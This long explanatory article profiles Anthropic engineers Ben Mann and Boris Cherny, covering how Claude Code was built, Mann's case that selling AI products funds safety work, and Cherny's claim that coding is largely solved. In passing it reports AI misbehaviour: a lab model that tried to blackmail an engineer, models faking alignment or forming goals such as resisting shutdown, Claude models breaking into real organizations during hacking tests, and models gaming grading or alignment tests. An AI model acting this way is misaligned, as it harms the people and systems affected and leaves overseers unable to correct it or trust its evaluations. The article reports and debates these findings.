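# Ben Mann and Boris Cherny: their work at Anthropic and their views on coding agents, autonomy and safety

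## Who Ben Mann and Boris Cherny are, and how Claude Code was built

Ben Mann and Boris Cherny are software engineers at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Mann helped build the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI and has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021. He co-leads Anthropic Labs, the team that turns new model abilities into experimental products. Cherny joined that team in 2024 and created Claude Code there. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, edits them and runs commands in repeated steps to finish a programming task. Anthropic released it in February 2025, and a year later its annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion.

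Both men are also known for arguing that selling AI products serves AI safety, that coding is largely solved, and that people can trust agents to act with fewer human approvals. They have spent years building and using Claude Code, and its history explains much of what they believe.

### Two careers

Mann was a software engineer at Google before he joined OpenAI, according to a profile on the website Mythos. At OpenAI he was the second of 31 authors on the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper showed that a model of this size could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Mann also gave demonstrations for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and worked on the technical transfer that let Microsoft run the model on its own systems. He then left with the group that founded Anthropic,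 where he ran the first product team and later Labs.

According to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), a Chinese profile and interview digest, Cherny spent almost seven years at Meta, where he rose to principal engineer and was responsible for Instagram's server architecture, developer infrastructure and code quality. The Pragmatic Engineer (2026), a podcast about software engineering, also credits him with leading code quality across Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. He wrote *Programming TypeScript*, a textbook on a version of JavaScript that catches many errors before a program runs. He joined Labs in September 2024.

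### What a coding agent does

In *129 posts tagged “claude-code”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes Claude Code as a way for Claude to "run tools in a loop on your own machine". It first ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but customers who spend exactly $50 still pay for delivery. The shop's programmer opens a terminal in the folder that holds the code, starts Claude Code and types a sentence describing the fault. Claude Code sends the sentence to the model, together with a list of tools the model can call: search the files, read a file, edit a file, run a command. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request to search for "delivery". The model has no access to the disk, so Claude Code, an ordinary program on the programmer's computer, does the search, adds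 the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

The model's next tool call reads the file that sets delivery fees, where one line grants free delivery when the total is greater than 50. The model then calls the editing tool to change the condition to "greater than or equal to", and Claude Code displays the change as a diff, with the old line in red and the new one in green. Anthropic promised on its 2025 product page, *Your code's new collaborator*, that the tool would never modify files without the user's explicit approval, so the programmer would press a key here to approve the edit. Next, the model runs the shop's automatic tests. One fails because the checkout page has its own copy of the old rule. Claude Code adds the error message to the conversation, the model corrects the second file, and the tests run again and pass. The model then replies in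 plain text without a tool call, which ends the loop.

A chat assistant would have stopped after the first suggestion and left the programmer to discover the second copy. An agent gets the result of its change back as new text. But a task now consists of many steps, and errors add up. If one mistake ruins a twenty-step task, a model that gets each step right 94 percent of the time finishes about 29 percent of such tasks. At 99 percent a step it finishes 82 percent, and at 99.5 percent about 90. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the relation is looser in practice, but it helps explain why a modest improvement in a model can make a frustrating agent useful.

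### From an editor plug-in to clide

Anthropic published its own history, *The Making of Claude Code*, on 7 July 2026, and *亲历者讲述* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng, retells it at length. The history is a company's retrospective account of its own success, told by people who took part, though they are fairly frank about what did not work.

The work on code began in 2021, when the researcher Dawn Drain joined and set out to train a model that could program at least as well as she could. Her group started with single short functions, and most of what the model wrote failed the tests. In 2022 the company decided to make products, and Mann recalls that the first was a coding assistant. It was a plug-in for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Users could chat with it and get several suggestions for a problem, but it could not look through a project by itself or run anything.

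Researchers added the missing capabilities over the following year or so. They gave the model search and connected it to a command line that stayed open inside a container (a sealed-off computing environment), so it could run its code and see the output. Drain also spent what she called an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs, because an agent working on an existing project has to specify exactly which lines to remove and which to add.

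These efforts led to clide, an internal command-line tool that was slow to start and needed a string of arcane commands, though some of what it did was well ahead of its time. Drain used it to answer questions about whole folders of code, which held far more text than a model could take in at once. Clide split the job among a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, and collected the answers. Soon after Cherny arrived, he wrote a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review) by hand, and his colleague Adam Wolff told him to use clide for it. Cherny pasted in the description of the problem, and clide produced the complete request. The change was only five to ten lines long, but he had never seen a tool do that.

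### Labs and the two-day demo

Mann had meanwhile started Labs after noticing that nobody yet sold a coding agent that really worked. ifeng, following Anthropic's history, reports that he assembled the team in January 2024, while Mythos reports that the unit was created in mid-2024. The January date is better supported. The later date may reflect when the team took on staff, since the two engineers who first built Claude Code arrived in August and September.

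Cherny first planned to build a tool that would check code for faults. The idea was a natural choice for someone who had run code quality at Meta, and the tool would do a small, well-defined part of a full agent's work. Mann rejected the plan and told him to attempt something big.

Cherny had barely used Anthropic's API, the interface through which outside programs call the model, so he began by playing with it. After about two days he had built Claude CLI (for "command-line interface"). He has said that nobody, including him, quite understood what it was. When he asked it what music he was listening to, it took a screenshot of Apple Music and read the title from the image. He posted the demo on the company's Slack and got two or three likes. The next day he walked into the office and saw red and green lines on the screen of a colleague, Robert Boyce, who was already using the demo to write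 code.

Anthropic was working towards a coding agent before Claude Code existed, but it did not plan the form the product took. It had spent three years training models to write code and use tools, and Mann had founded Labs with a coding agent in mind. In *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, a 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Cherny said that coding had long been the company's bet, but that no one had asked him for a command-line tool. He usually describes the product as an accident. "There was no master plan," he said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 podcast interview with him and Cat Wu, the product manager.

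From October 2024, Cherny worked almost entirely on Claude Code, including on weekends, and every week he asked Raphael Lee, the engineering lead of Labs, for more engineers. Sid Bidasaria became the second engineer on the project, and Mann did some of the early work. Wolff, the team's first manager, wanted to keep it small because he expected a larger group to over-design the product and spend its time in meetings. Cherny disagreed at the time but has since conceded that the small team helped.

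### Building for the next model

Mann's advice was based on a rule about timing, which Cherny stated in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*: "we build for the model six months from now." According to ifeng, Mann says a team should build something that succeeds only 20 or 30 percent of the time today, because it may succeed 80 percent of the time with the next generation of model and more than 90 percent with the one after that. This takes a high tolerance for failure, since the builders spend months with a product that mostly does not work.

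The rule was a reason not to build an editor. Designing a good editor means deciding in detail where a human steps in, such as which suggestions appear, how to accept them and which files the model may see. Those decisions suit the model available at the time, and a better model makes many of them pointless. A terminal needs hardly any such design, and it gives the model access to every file in the folder and every program the user can run. Cherny told Latent Space that a team wanting broad appeal at once would have built something like Cursor, an editor with AI built in, which he used and admired. He wanted a product at a much earlier stage, one that might be big in a year.

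The team took the same approach to Claude Code's internals. To shorten conversations that grow too long for the model to take in, they tried several schemes for trimming old messages and ended up asking Claude to write a summary. For memory, they considered elaborate architectures but shipped a plain text file that Claude Code loads when it starts. Cherny compared the product to a Unix utility, one of the small programs that users chain together. A programmer with a thousand style violations could start a thousand copies of Claude and have each fix one.

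Later evidence suggests the rule still guides the product. By August 2026, Cherny's team had deleted more than 80 percent of the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) for Opus 5. Huxiu reports that in some of the team's tests, the model did better without the deleted instructions. Cherny now advises developers to delete their custom instructions every six months and restore only those that the model repeatedly fails without.

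One success does not prove the rule, which is easier to follow inside a company that trains its own models and knows roughly when the next will arrive, while an outside developer has to guess. Building for an editor also worked for others. Investors valued Cursor's maker at $9 billion when Latent Space spoke to Cherny in 2025, and Claude Code soon gained connections to VS Code and other editors. The terminal let Anthropic put a working agent in front of people early and with little work, but that does not show it was the right place for one.

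### Release

About 20 percent of Anthropic's engineers tried Claude Code on the day they got it, and 50 percent were using it by the fifth day, according to *How Claude Code is built* (2025), an article from the newsletter behind The Pragmatic Engineer podcast. Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked, "Are you forcing engineers to use this? Why is everyone using it?" The figures may overstate wider demand, because Anthropic's staff paid nothing for a tool that could cost an outside user several dollars a day, and they could complain directly to the people who made it.

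Anthropic was unsure whether to release Claude Code, because if it made Anthropic's engineers faster, it would help competitors too. "We thought it could be our secret sauce," Cherny said, as quoted by the blog Foxxe Labs. But the company could also learn from a release. Cherny told Latent Space that part of the purpose was to find out how people use agents, which fits Mann's broader view that products help safety research.

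The project was approved in December 2024. Six or seven people from Labs and other teams joined a final two-week sprint and built features including the login and the button for reporting problems. They had no strict review process. Cherny had added automatic updates early on, so a colleague who complained about a bug might get a fix within minutes.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version for trial use. Wu remembers that testers before the launch liked the idea but found many bugs. Reactions after the launch were also mixed. Austin Ray, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, decided within five minutes that it would change everything and went from desk to desk getting colleagues to install it. At Anthropic, Tristan Hume found it of little use for his performance work, which depended on hardware code with no public documentation.

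Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, alongside the Claude 4 models, which the people in Anthropic's history treat as the turning point. This is roughly what Mann's rule predicts, since the product had existed for months and a better model made it work for many more people. Claude Code's success is therefore partly due to the underlying models, and nobody has separated their contribution from the product's own. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code's run-rate revenue, meaning current income projected over a full year, had passed $2.5 billion and more than doubled since the start of January (quoted in Willison, 2026).

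### Two weeks at Anysphere

In early July 2025, about six weeks after Claude Code's general release, Cherny and Wu left Anthropic for Anysphere, a large customer for Anthropic's models whose product, Cursor, competed with Claude Code. Both returned about two weeks later.

Cherny gave his reasons on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in February 2026. He said he had gone because he was a fan of Cursor and the team had impressed him, but he then missed the mission that had first drawn him to Anthropic, its stated aim of making advanced AI safe. He gave this explanation seven months later, as a senior Anthropic employee, and it does not cover what either company offered him.

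### Their positions in 2026

Cherny's colleagues in the 2024 Labs group also made Claude's desktop app and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The team was called Frontiers for a time in 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic expanded it, and Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who had been Anthropic's chief product officer for two years, joined Mann there. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* credits the same experimental approach with Skills (packages of instructions that Claude loads for particular tasks), Claude in Chrome, which operates a web browser, and Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who do not program. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that his team had built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

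Fortune gave Cherny's title that month as head of Claude Code, and Huxiu still described him as its creator and head in August. He was billed as "creator of Claude Code" when he spoke at the Computer History Museum in California on 23 September. *Boris Cherny at the Computer History Museum* (Ko, 2026) describes the event.

Mann's status as a co-founder received a little news coverage in October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, created by the company, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The share can't be used to elect the majority of the board, which a separate trust elects. It is held by a company owned by seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Mann is not one of the seven. In a footnote on page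 248, Anthropic acknowledges that he has been there since the founding and is "often referred to as a co-founder", but states that he will have no part in deciding how the share votes and that "co-founders" elsewhere in the document does not include him.

*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) uses reporting by the San Francisco Standard to show that the company had not been consistent about whether Mann was a co-founder. Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders at an event in 2024, and a company video that December featured seven. Yet on 14 October 2026, twelve days before the filing, Anthropic referred to "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened its Singapore office. A spokesperson told the Standard that Mann's role had not changed and that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder."

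## Mann's case that selling products serves AI safety

Anthropic sells advanced AI, but its share prospectus warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Mann explained on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in July 2025 how he reconciles selling advanced AI with its risks. The transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), is machine-made and has occasional errors in names.

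Mann's argument starts with Anthropic's founders, who believed that OpenAI did not put safety first. They wanted to do safety research on the most capable models, so they had to train such models themselves. Training is expensive, and products bring in the money for it. Without products, Mann said, Anthropic would lack the "mindshare, policy influence, and revenue to fund our future safety research". He gave up AI research to work on products for this reason. He said he had to convince the whole company that it should have a product at all.

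Mann bases his view of OpenAI on his time working there. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, spoke of a safety tribe, a research tribe and a startup tribe that had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong approach for a company whose stated mission was to make advanced AI safe, and felt that safety lost when it mattered. Several former employees gave Nolan a similar account, though some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally. Mann grants that OpenAI's choices made sense for anyone who expected safety to be easy or the danger tiny.

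### Studying the most capable models

Mann's best evidence that safety research needs strong models is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge spot the flaws. His colleagues tried it early on and got basically no results, because the models were not good enough. By 2025, he said, it was working. He also wants to find dangerous behaviour before it appears in ordinary use. Anthropic had published an experiment in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer. Mann defended such work and gave it as a reason to have the best models and "exercise them in laboratory settings, where it's safe".

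The laboratory has turned out to be less safe than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious. Anthropic found and published these cases itself, as Mann would want, but they show that testing a capable model is itself risky.

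A researcher can also study frontier models without working for the company that trains them. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, does this. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. Mann could reply that METR depends on companies choosing to let it in, and that a company founded by safety researchers is more likely to do so. Safety research does seem to need access to frontier models, but it is less clear that safety researchers have to build them.

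### Revenue and influence

Anthropic's Claude Code alone brings in billions of dollars a year, and the market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. Mann estimated in 2025 that fewer than a thousand people worldwide worked on AI safety, while the industry was investing about $300 billion a year. In a field that small, even a modest share of a large company's income could make a big difference.

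But the same income pays for making models more capable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews nine criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Amodei's reply. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, where Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business. That is fair, but critics object because ordinary business at a frontier company means building stronger models faster. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would harm it too much.

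Cherny sees another benefit in products. In a March 2026 talk, summarized in Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), he recalled that the team he joined was meant to find out where products could produce the signals needed to improve the models. People who use a coding agent all day will come across failures that no tester thought of. Finding these failures helps safety when they are dangerous and someone studies them, but the same signals also make the model better at programming.

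On influence, Mann said that Anthropic had testified to Congress about how models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that policymakers trusted the company because it published its models' bad behaviour. Amodei added that Anthropic played a key part in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Calvin pointed to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Calvin also pointed to a letter, later walked back, that blamed the hacking incidents on misconfiguration rather than on the model's goals. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled both better. So the company has the influence Mann hoped for, but has not always used it in ways that safety advocates welcome.

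### The claim that safety and capability are "convex"

Mann said that Anthropic at first expected to have to choose between safety and being at the frontier. It then found the relation to be "kind of convex", by which he meant that work on one helps with the other. (Economists would call the two complements.)

Mann's example is Claude's character. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, people particularly liked its personality, which came out of alignment research (work on making models act as people intend). Amanda Askell and others had studied what it means for a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and how it can refuse a request without shutting the person down. Mann connects this work to much larger dangers with the old story of a wish granted too literally. A model that understands what people mean, and not only what they say, is more pleasant to use and less likely to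 do something disastrous when following an instruction.

He also cites Constitutional AI, a training method in which the model corrects its own answers by a list of written principles. Mann explained it with the prompt "Write me a story" and a principle that people should be nice to each other and avoid hate speech. Suppose the model's first draft makes fun of a character's religion. Training then goes through these steps:

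1. The model works out which principles apply to the prompt, and finds this one.
2. It checks the draft against the principle. If the draft complies, nothing more happens.
3. This draft does not comply, so the model writes a criticism of it and then a new version without the mockery.
4. Anthropic removes the first draft and the criticism, and trains the model to go straight from the prompt to the corrected story.

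After many such examples, the model should write acceptable stories on the first attempt. People choose the principles, some of which came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but no one has to grade each answer. Mann says customers like being able to read the principles and decide whether they trust the model, so the method also helps sales.

Constitutional AI is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace those of human raters. Mann acknowledged that a model cannot correct a mistake it does not recognize. He also warned that a model improving itself could acquire secret goals, such as gaining power or resisting shutdown, which Anthropic had seen in laboratory experiments. His answer is to let models test their ideas against reality, as scientists do. This works well for code, which either passes its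 tests or fails them, but it is less clear what test would expose a model's hidden motive.

Claude's popularity is decent evidence that safety work can improve a product in ways users notice. But Mann's example has a serious problem, because the catastrophic risks he cares about depend on how a model behaves in situations its training did not cover. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

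METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a related conclusion in October. It examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or acting against people's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. If the reviewers are right, this protection weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic's commercial success makes the safety problem harder.

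### Mann's forecasts and the three worlds

In the 2025 interview, Mann put the chance of some kind of superintelligence by about 2028 at 50 percent. He said he mostly deferred to forecasters. The transcript names the forecasting site Metaculus, but he joked that the forecasters had kept a domain name that no longer matched their forecast, which fits the *AI 2027* scenario better. He based the date on the steady improvement of models with scale, the easy gains still left in training, and the growth of data centres and their power supply. He would recognize the change when AI could do a large share of paid jobs, or when the world economy grew by more than 10 percent a year instead of about 3 percent. Even then, he expected the effects to take time to spread.

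He put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, including human extinction, at between 0 and 10 percent. To explain the wide range, he described three possible worlds, which he took from an Anthropic blog post:

- **Alignment is easy.** Models turn out well by default, and the main job is to speed up progress and spread the benefits. Mann thinks the evidence points against this, because laboratory models have pretended to be aligned while pursuing something else.
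- **Alignment is practically impossible.** Anthropic's job would then be to prove it and get the world to slow down, as countries have done to some extent with nuclear weapons. He thought this less likely because the company's techniques seemed to be working.
- **The outcome depends on what people do.** Mann thinks this is probably the real world, and that things will go badly in it if companies simply do whatever makes the most money.

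He gave no exact figure within the range because people are bad at forecasting unlikely events, especially when nothing similar has happened before.

Mann thinks even a small risk from AI justifies safety work. He said people would think twice about boarding a flight if they heard it had a 1 percent chance of crashing, and with AI the whole future of humanity is at stake. So few people work on the problem that each can make a difference. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of extinction is 5 percent and safety research lowers it to 4.5 percent. With a population of eight billion, that reduction would save 40 million lives on average, without counting future generations.

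This is a good argument for safety research, but it applies equally well to someone at METR or a university. To justify a frontier company, Mann also has to show that the company reduces the risk more than it increases it by speeding up the race. If its research cut the risk by half a percentage point but its products added a full point, the world would be worse off.

Others rate the danger much higher than Mann did. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone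 killed". If they are right, safety research is more urgent than Mann said, but there is also a stronger case against building more powerful models.

### What happened to the safety levels

Mann's argument holds only if something stops Anthropic when making money conflicts with staying safe. In 2025 he pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels and tied safeguards to how dangerous the models could be. Mann said that Anthropic was then at level 3, which carried a little risk of harm. At level 4, he said, a bad actor could use a model to cause significant loss of life, and at level 5 a model could cause extinction, either through misuse or because it was misaligned.

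Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the policy with version 3.0 in early 2026. According to Calvin, the new version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei defends the flexibility as necessary, and it may well be, since tests in this field soon become useless. But if the company can change a rule when it becomes inconvenient, outsiders have less reason to believe that it will put safety before revenue.

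Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports, which rate several threats separately. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too good for its best tests. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These disclosures are useful, and few companies would volunteer them.

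The rating for automated research matters most for Mann's timeline, because AI that can do AI research might improve itself very quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

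### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A year after the interview, Mann signed a public letter about this danger, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz prints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

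Cherny signed too, as head of Claude Code. A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 533 from Anthropic. The signers include Mike Krieger, who leads Labs with Mann, and several people from Claude Code's early history, among them Adam Wolff, Raphael Lee and Tristan Hume. Anthropic itself endorsed the letter, as did OpenAI.

The letter is partly consistent with selling frontier products. It says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. On this view, Anthropic would achieve little by stopping while its competitors carried on, so it keeps selling and asks for rules that would bind everyone. The letter is also preparation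 for Mann's second world, where Anthropic's job would be to get everyone to slow down.

It fits less well with his claim that safety and capability help each other. If safety work always gave companies an advantage, they wouldn't need an international agreement to take the time for it. Some of Anthropic's staff made this point when they signed. Jeremy Hadfield wrote that the pace of AI puts pressure on companies to cut corners on safety, and Grace Atwood wrote that safety gets only brief attention before everyone returns to the race. Anthropic's products are part of that race, since every good release gives competitors a reason to hurry.

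However, companies have some room to act alone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Critics think the signatories should have gone further. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Mann worked for a couple of months, said the letter understated the danger and objected to its opening assumption that AI is good and needs a little extra care. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned in September over safety. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI.

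Anthropic's answer to such critics is what Amodei calls the "race to the top". The company hopes that by building AI carefully and still succeeding commercially, it will make its competitors compete on safety. Amodei says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He lists steps from the past year that he says cost Anthropic money, including strong filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for these steps but thinks other considerations forced it to take several of them.

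### What would settle the question

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if Anthropic had never sold anything, but some evidence would help test Mann's case. If there is a race to the top, other companies would copy Anthropic's expensive safety measures before a law or an accident forced them to. Figures for how much money and computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, and how much to making models more capable, would show whether revenue funds what Mann said it would. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic holding back a profitable model for safety reasons that outsiders could check, while a competitor released a similar one.

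The hardest part is measuring safety. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to tell whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that a model with good scores on alignment tests may have just learned to pass them. Checking Mann's convexity claim requires tests that a model cannot learn to game, run by people with no stake in the result. If models kept doing better on such tests as they became more capable, that would be strong evidence for his view. If they did worse, Anthropic's revenue would be funding increasingly dangerous models, even though it was meant to help make AI safer.

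## Cherny's claim that coding is largely solved, and what it means for jobs

Cherny made his best-known claim in February 2026 in *Head of Claude Code*, an episode of Lenny Rachitsky's podcast. "At this point, coding is largely solved," he said, "at least for the kind of programming that I do." The episode's subtitle repeated the claim without the qualification. Cherny has since complained that people take the line out of context, but he went further a few moments later in the episode, when he called coding "pretty much solved" and said he expected this to become true for every kind of codebase over the next few months.

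By late spring he was more careful. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said that he works on "pretty simple codebases", such as Claude Code and Anthropic's desktop and mobile apps. He said that customers like NASA have very large and complicated codebases, where the model still makes mistakes and coding is "not solved yet". He also said that typing code used to take up about half of his day. He spent the rest talking to users, planning and debugging, and his claim does not cover all of that work.

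Cherny's kind of programming suits an agent unusually well. Claude Code's codebase is new, Claude wrote most of it, and the team has built an environment where Claude can run and test the product on its own. Cherny's colleagues also test it by using it every day. An engineer who maintains decades-old control software may have none of these advantages.

### Cherny's figures

Cherny said on Rachitsky's podcast that Claude Code wrote perhaps 20 percent of his code when it came out in February 2025, and perhaps 30 percent that May. He has also put the early figure at about 10 percent. Claude Code has written all of his code since November 2025. He still reads the code, and says he ships 10, 20 or 30 pull requests every day.

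His output in December 2025 was a little lower. In a post that Willison quotes, Cherny counted 259 pull requests in thirty days, or just under nine a day. They added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, a net gain of about 2,000. Removing code is often good engineering, but the totals don't show whether the removals were useful clean-up or the result of writing the same feature twice.

Mann had given a higher figure in July 2025. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he said that Claude wrote about 95 percent of the code, and that a better way to put it was that "we write 10x more code or 20x more code". The 20x figure follows if people still write as much code as before and that code is now 5 percent of the total. But the share of code that AI writes is a very poor measure of how much more work gets done, since the same calculation would give infinite output for Cherny, who writes no code by hand.

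Cherny's figures for Anthropic's engineers as a group are closer to a measure of productivity. On the podcast he said that pull requests per engineer had tripled in a year, a rise of 200 percent, while the engineering team had grown about fourfold. At other times he has put the gain at 150 percent and about 250 percent. For comparison, he said that hundreds of people working on productivity at Meta might achieve a gain of a few percentage points in a year.

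However, a pull request has no fixed size. The shop programmer who corrected the free-delivery rule in two files could submit the change as one pull request or two, and customers would get the same result. Lines of code have the same weakness as a measure. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its code output had grown roughly eightfold from its 2021–2025 level, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*).

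Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, interviewed 53 people and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Staff reported a much lower productivity gain, 50 percent, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. The models have improved since then, which may explain part of the gap between 50 and 200 percent, but the two figures also measure different things. A team that merges three times as many changes may be doing a lot of work that it would once have judged not worth the effort. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what spending on AI measures, a quarter of respondents described tasks they would otherwise have put off or given to someone else. One was a problem that would have taken weeks, "so we would never have picked it up". Such work can be valuable, but it is worth less than the weeks it would have taken, or someone would have done it already.

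### What happens when researchers measure it

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research up to August, finds that the measured benefit of AI shrinks as studies broaden. In an early laboratory experiment, programmers using AI finished a simple task about 55 percent faster. In a field trial with 4,867 developers at three organizations, those using AI completed 26 percent more tasks a week. In METR's first trial, AI made developers slower.

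Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe that trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, which were large and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers chose at random whether AI could be used for each one. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, they could not inflate the result by splitting up their work or writing longer code. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

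This result is now out of date, since most of the developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and even Cherny was writing most of his own code then. The gap between what the developers believed and their measured times is still relevant, and it is a good reason to be careful with surveys, including Anthropic's.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out no effect. Both probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI even for pay, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks they did not want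 to do without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but its data were very weak evidence of how much.

Microsoft studied a much larger group after giving its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's similar Copilot CLI in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers who took up the tools merged 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, a gain that lasted through the four months of the study. Engineers merged 11.4 percent more in weeks when they used Claude Code than in weeks when they didn't, and 24.9 percent more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the engineers chose whether to use the tools. The engineers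 also already had AI in their editors, so the 24 percent is only the extra benefit of a command-line agent, but it is still far below 200 percent.

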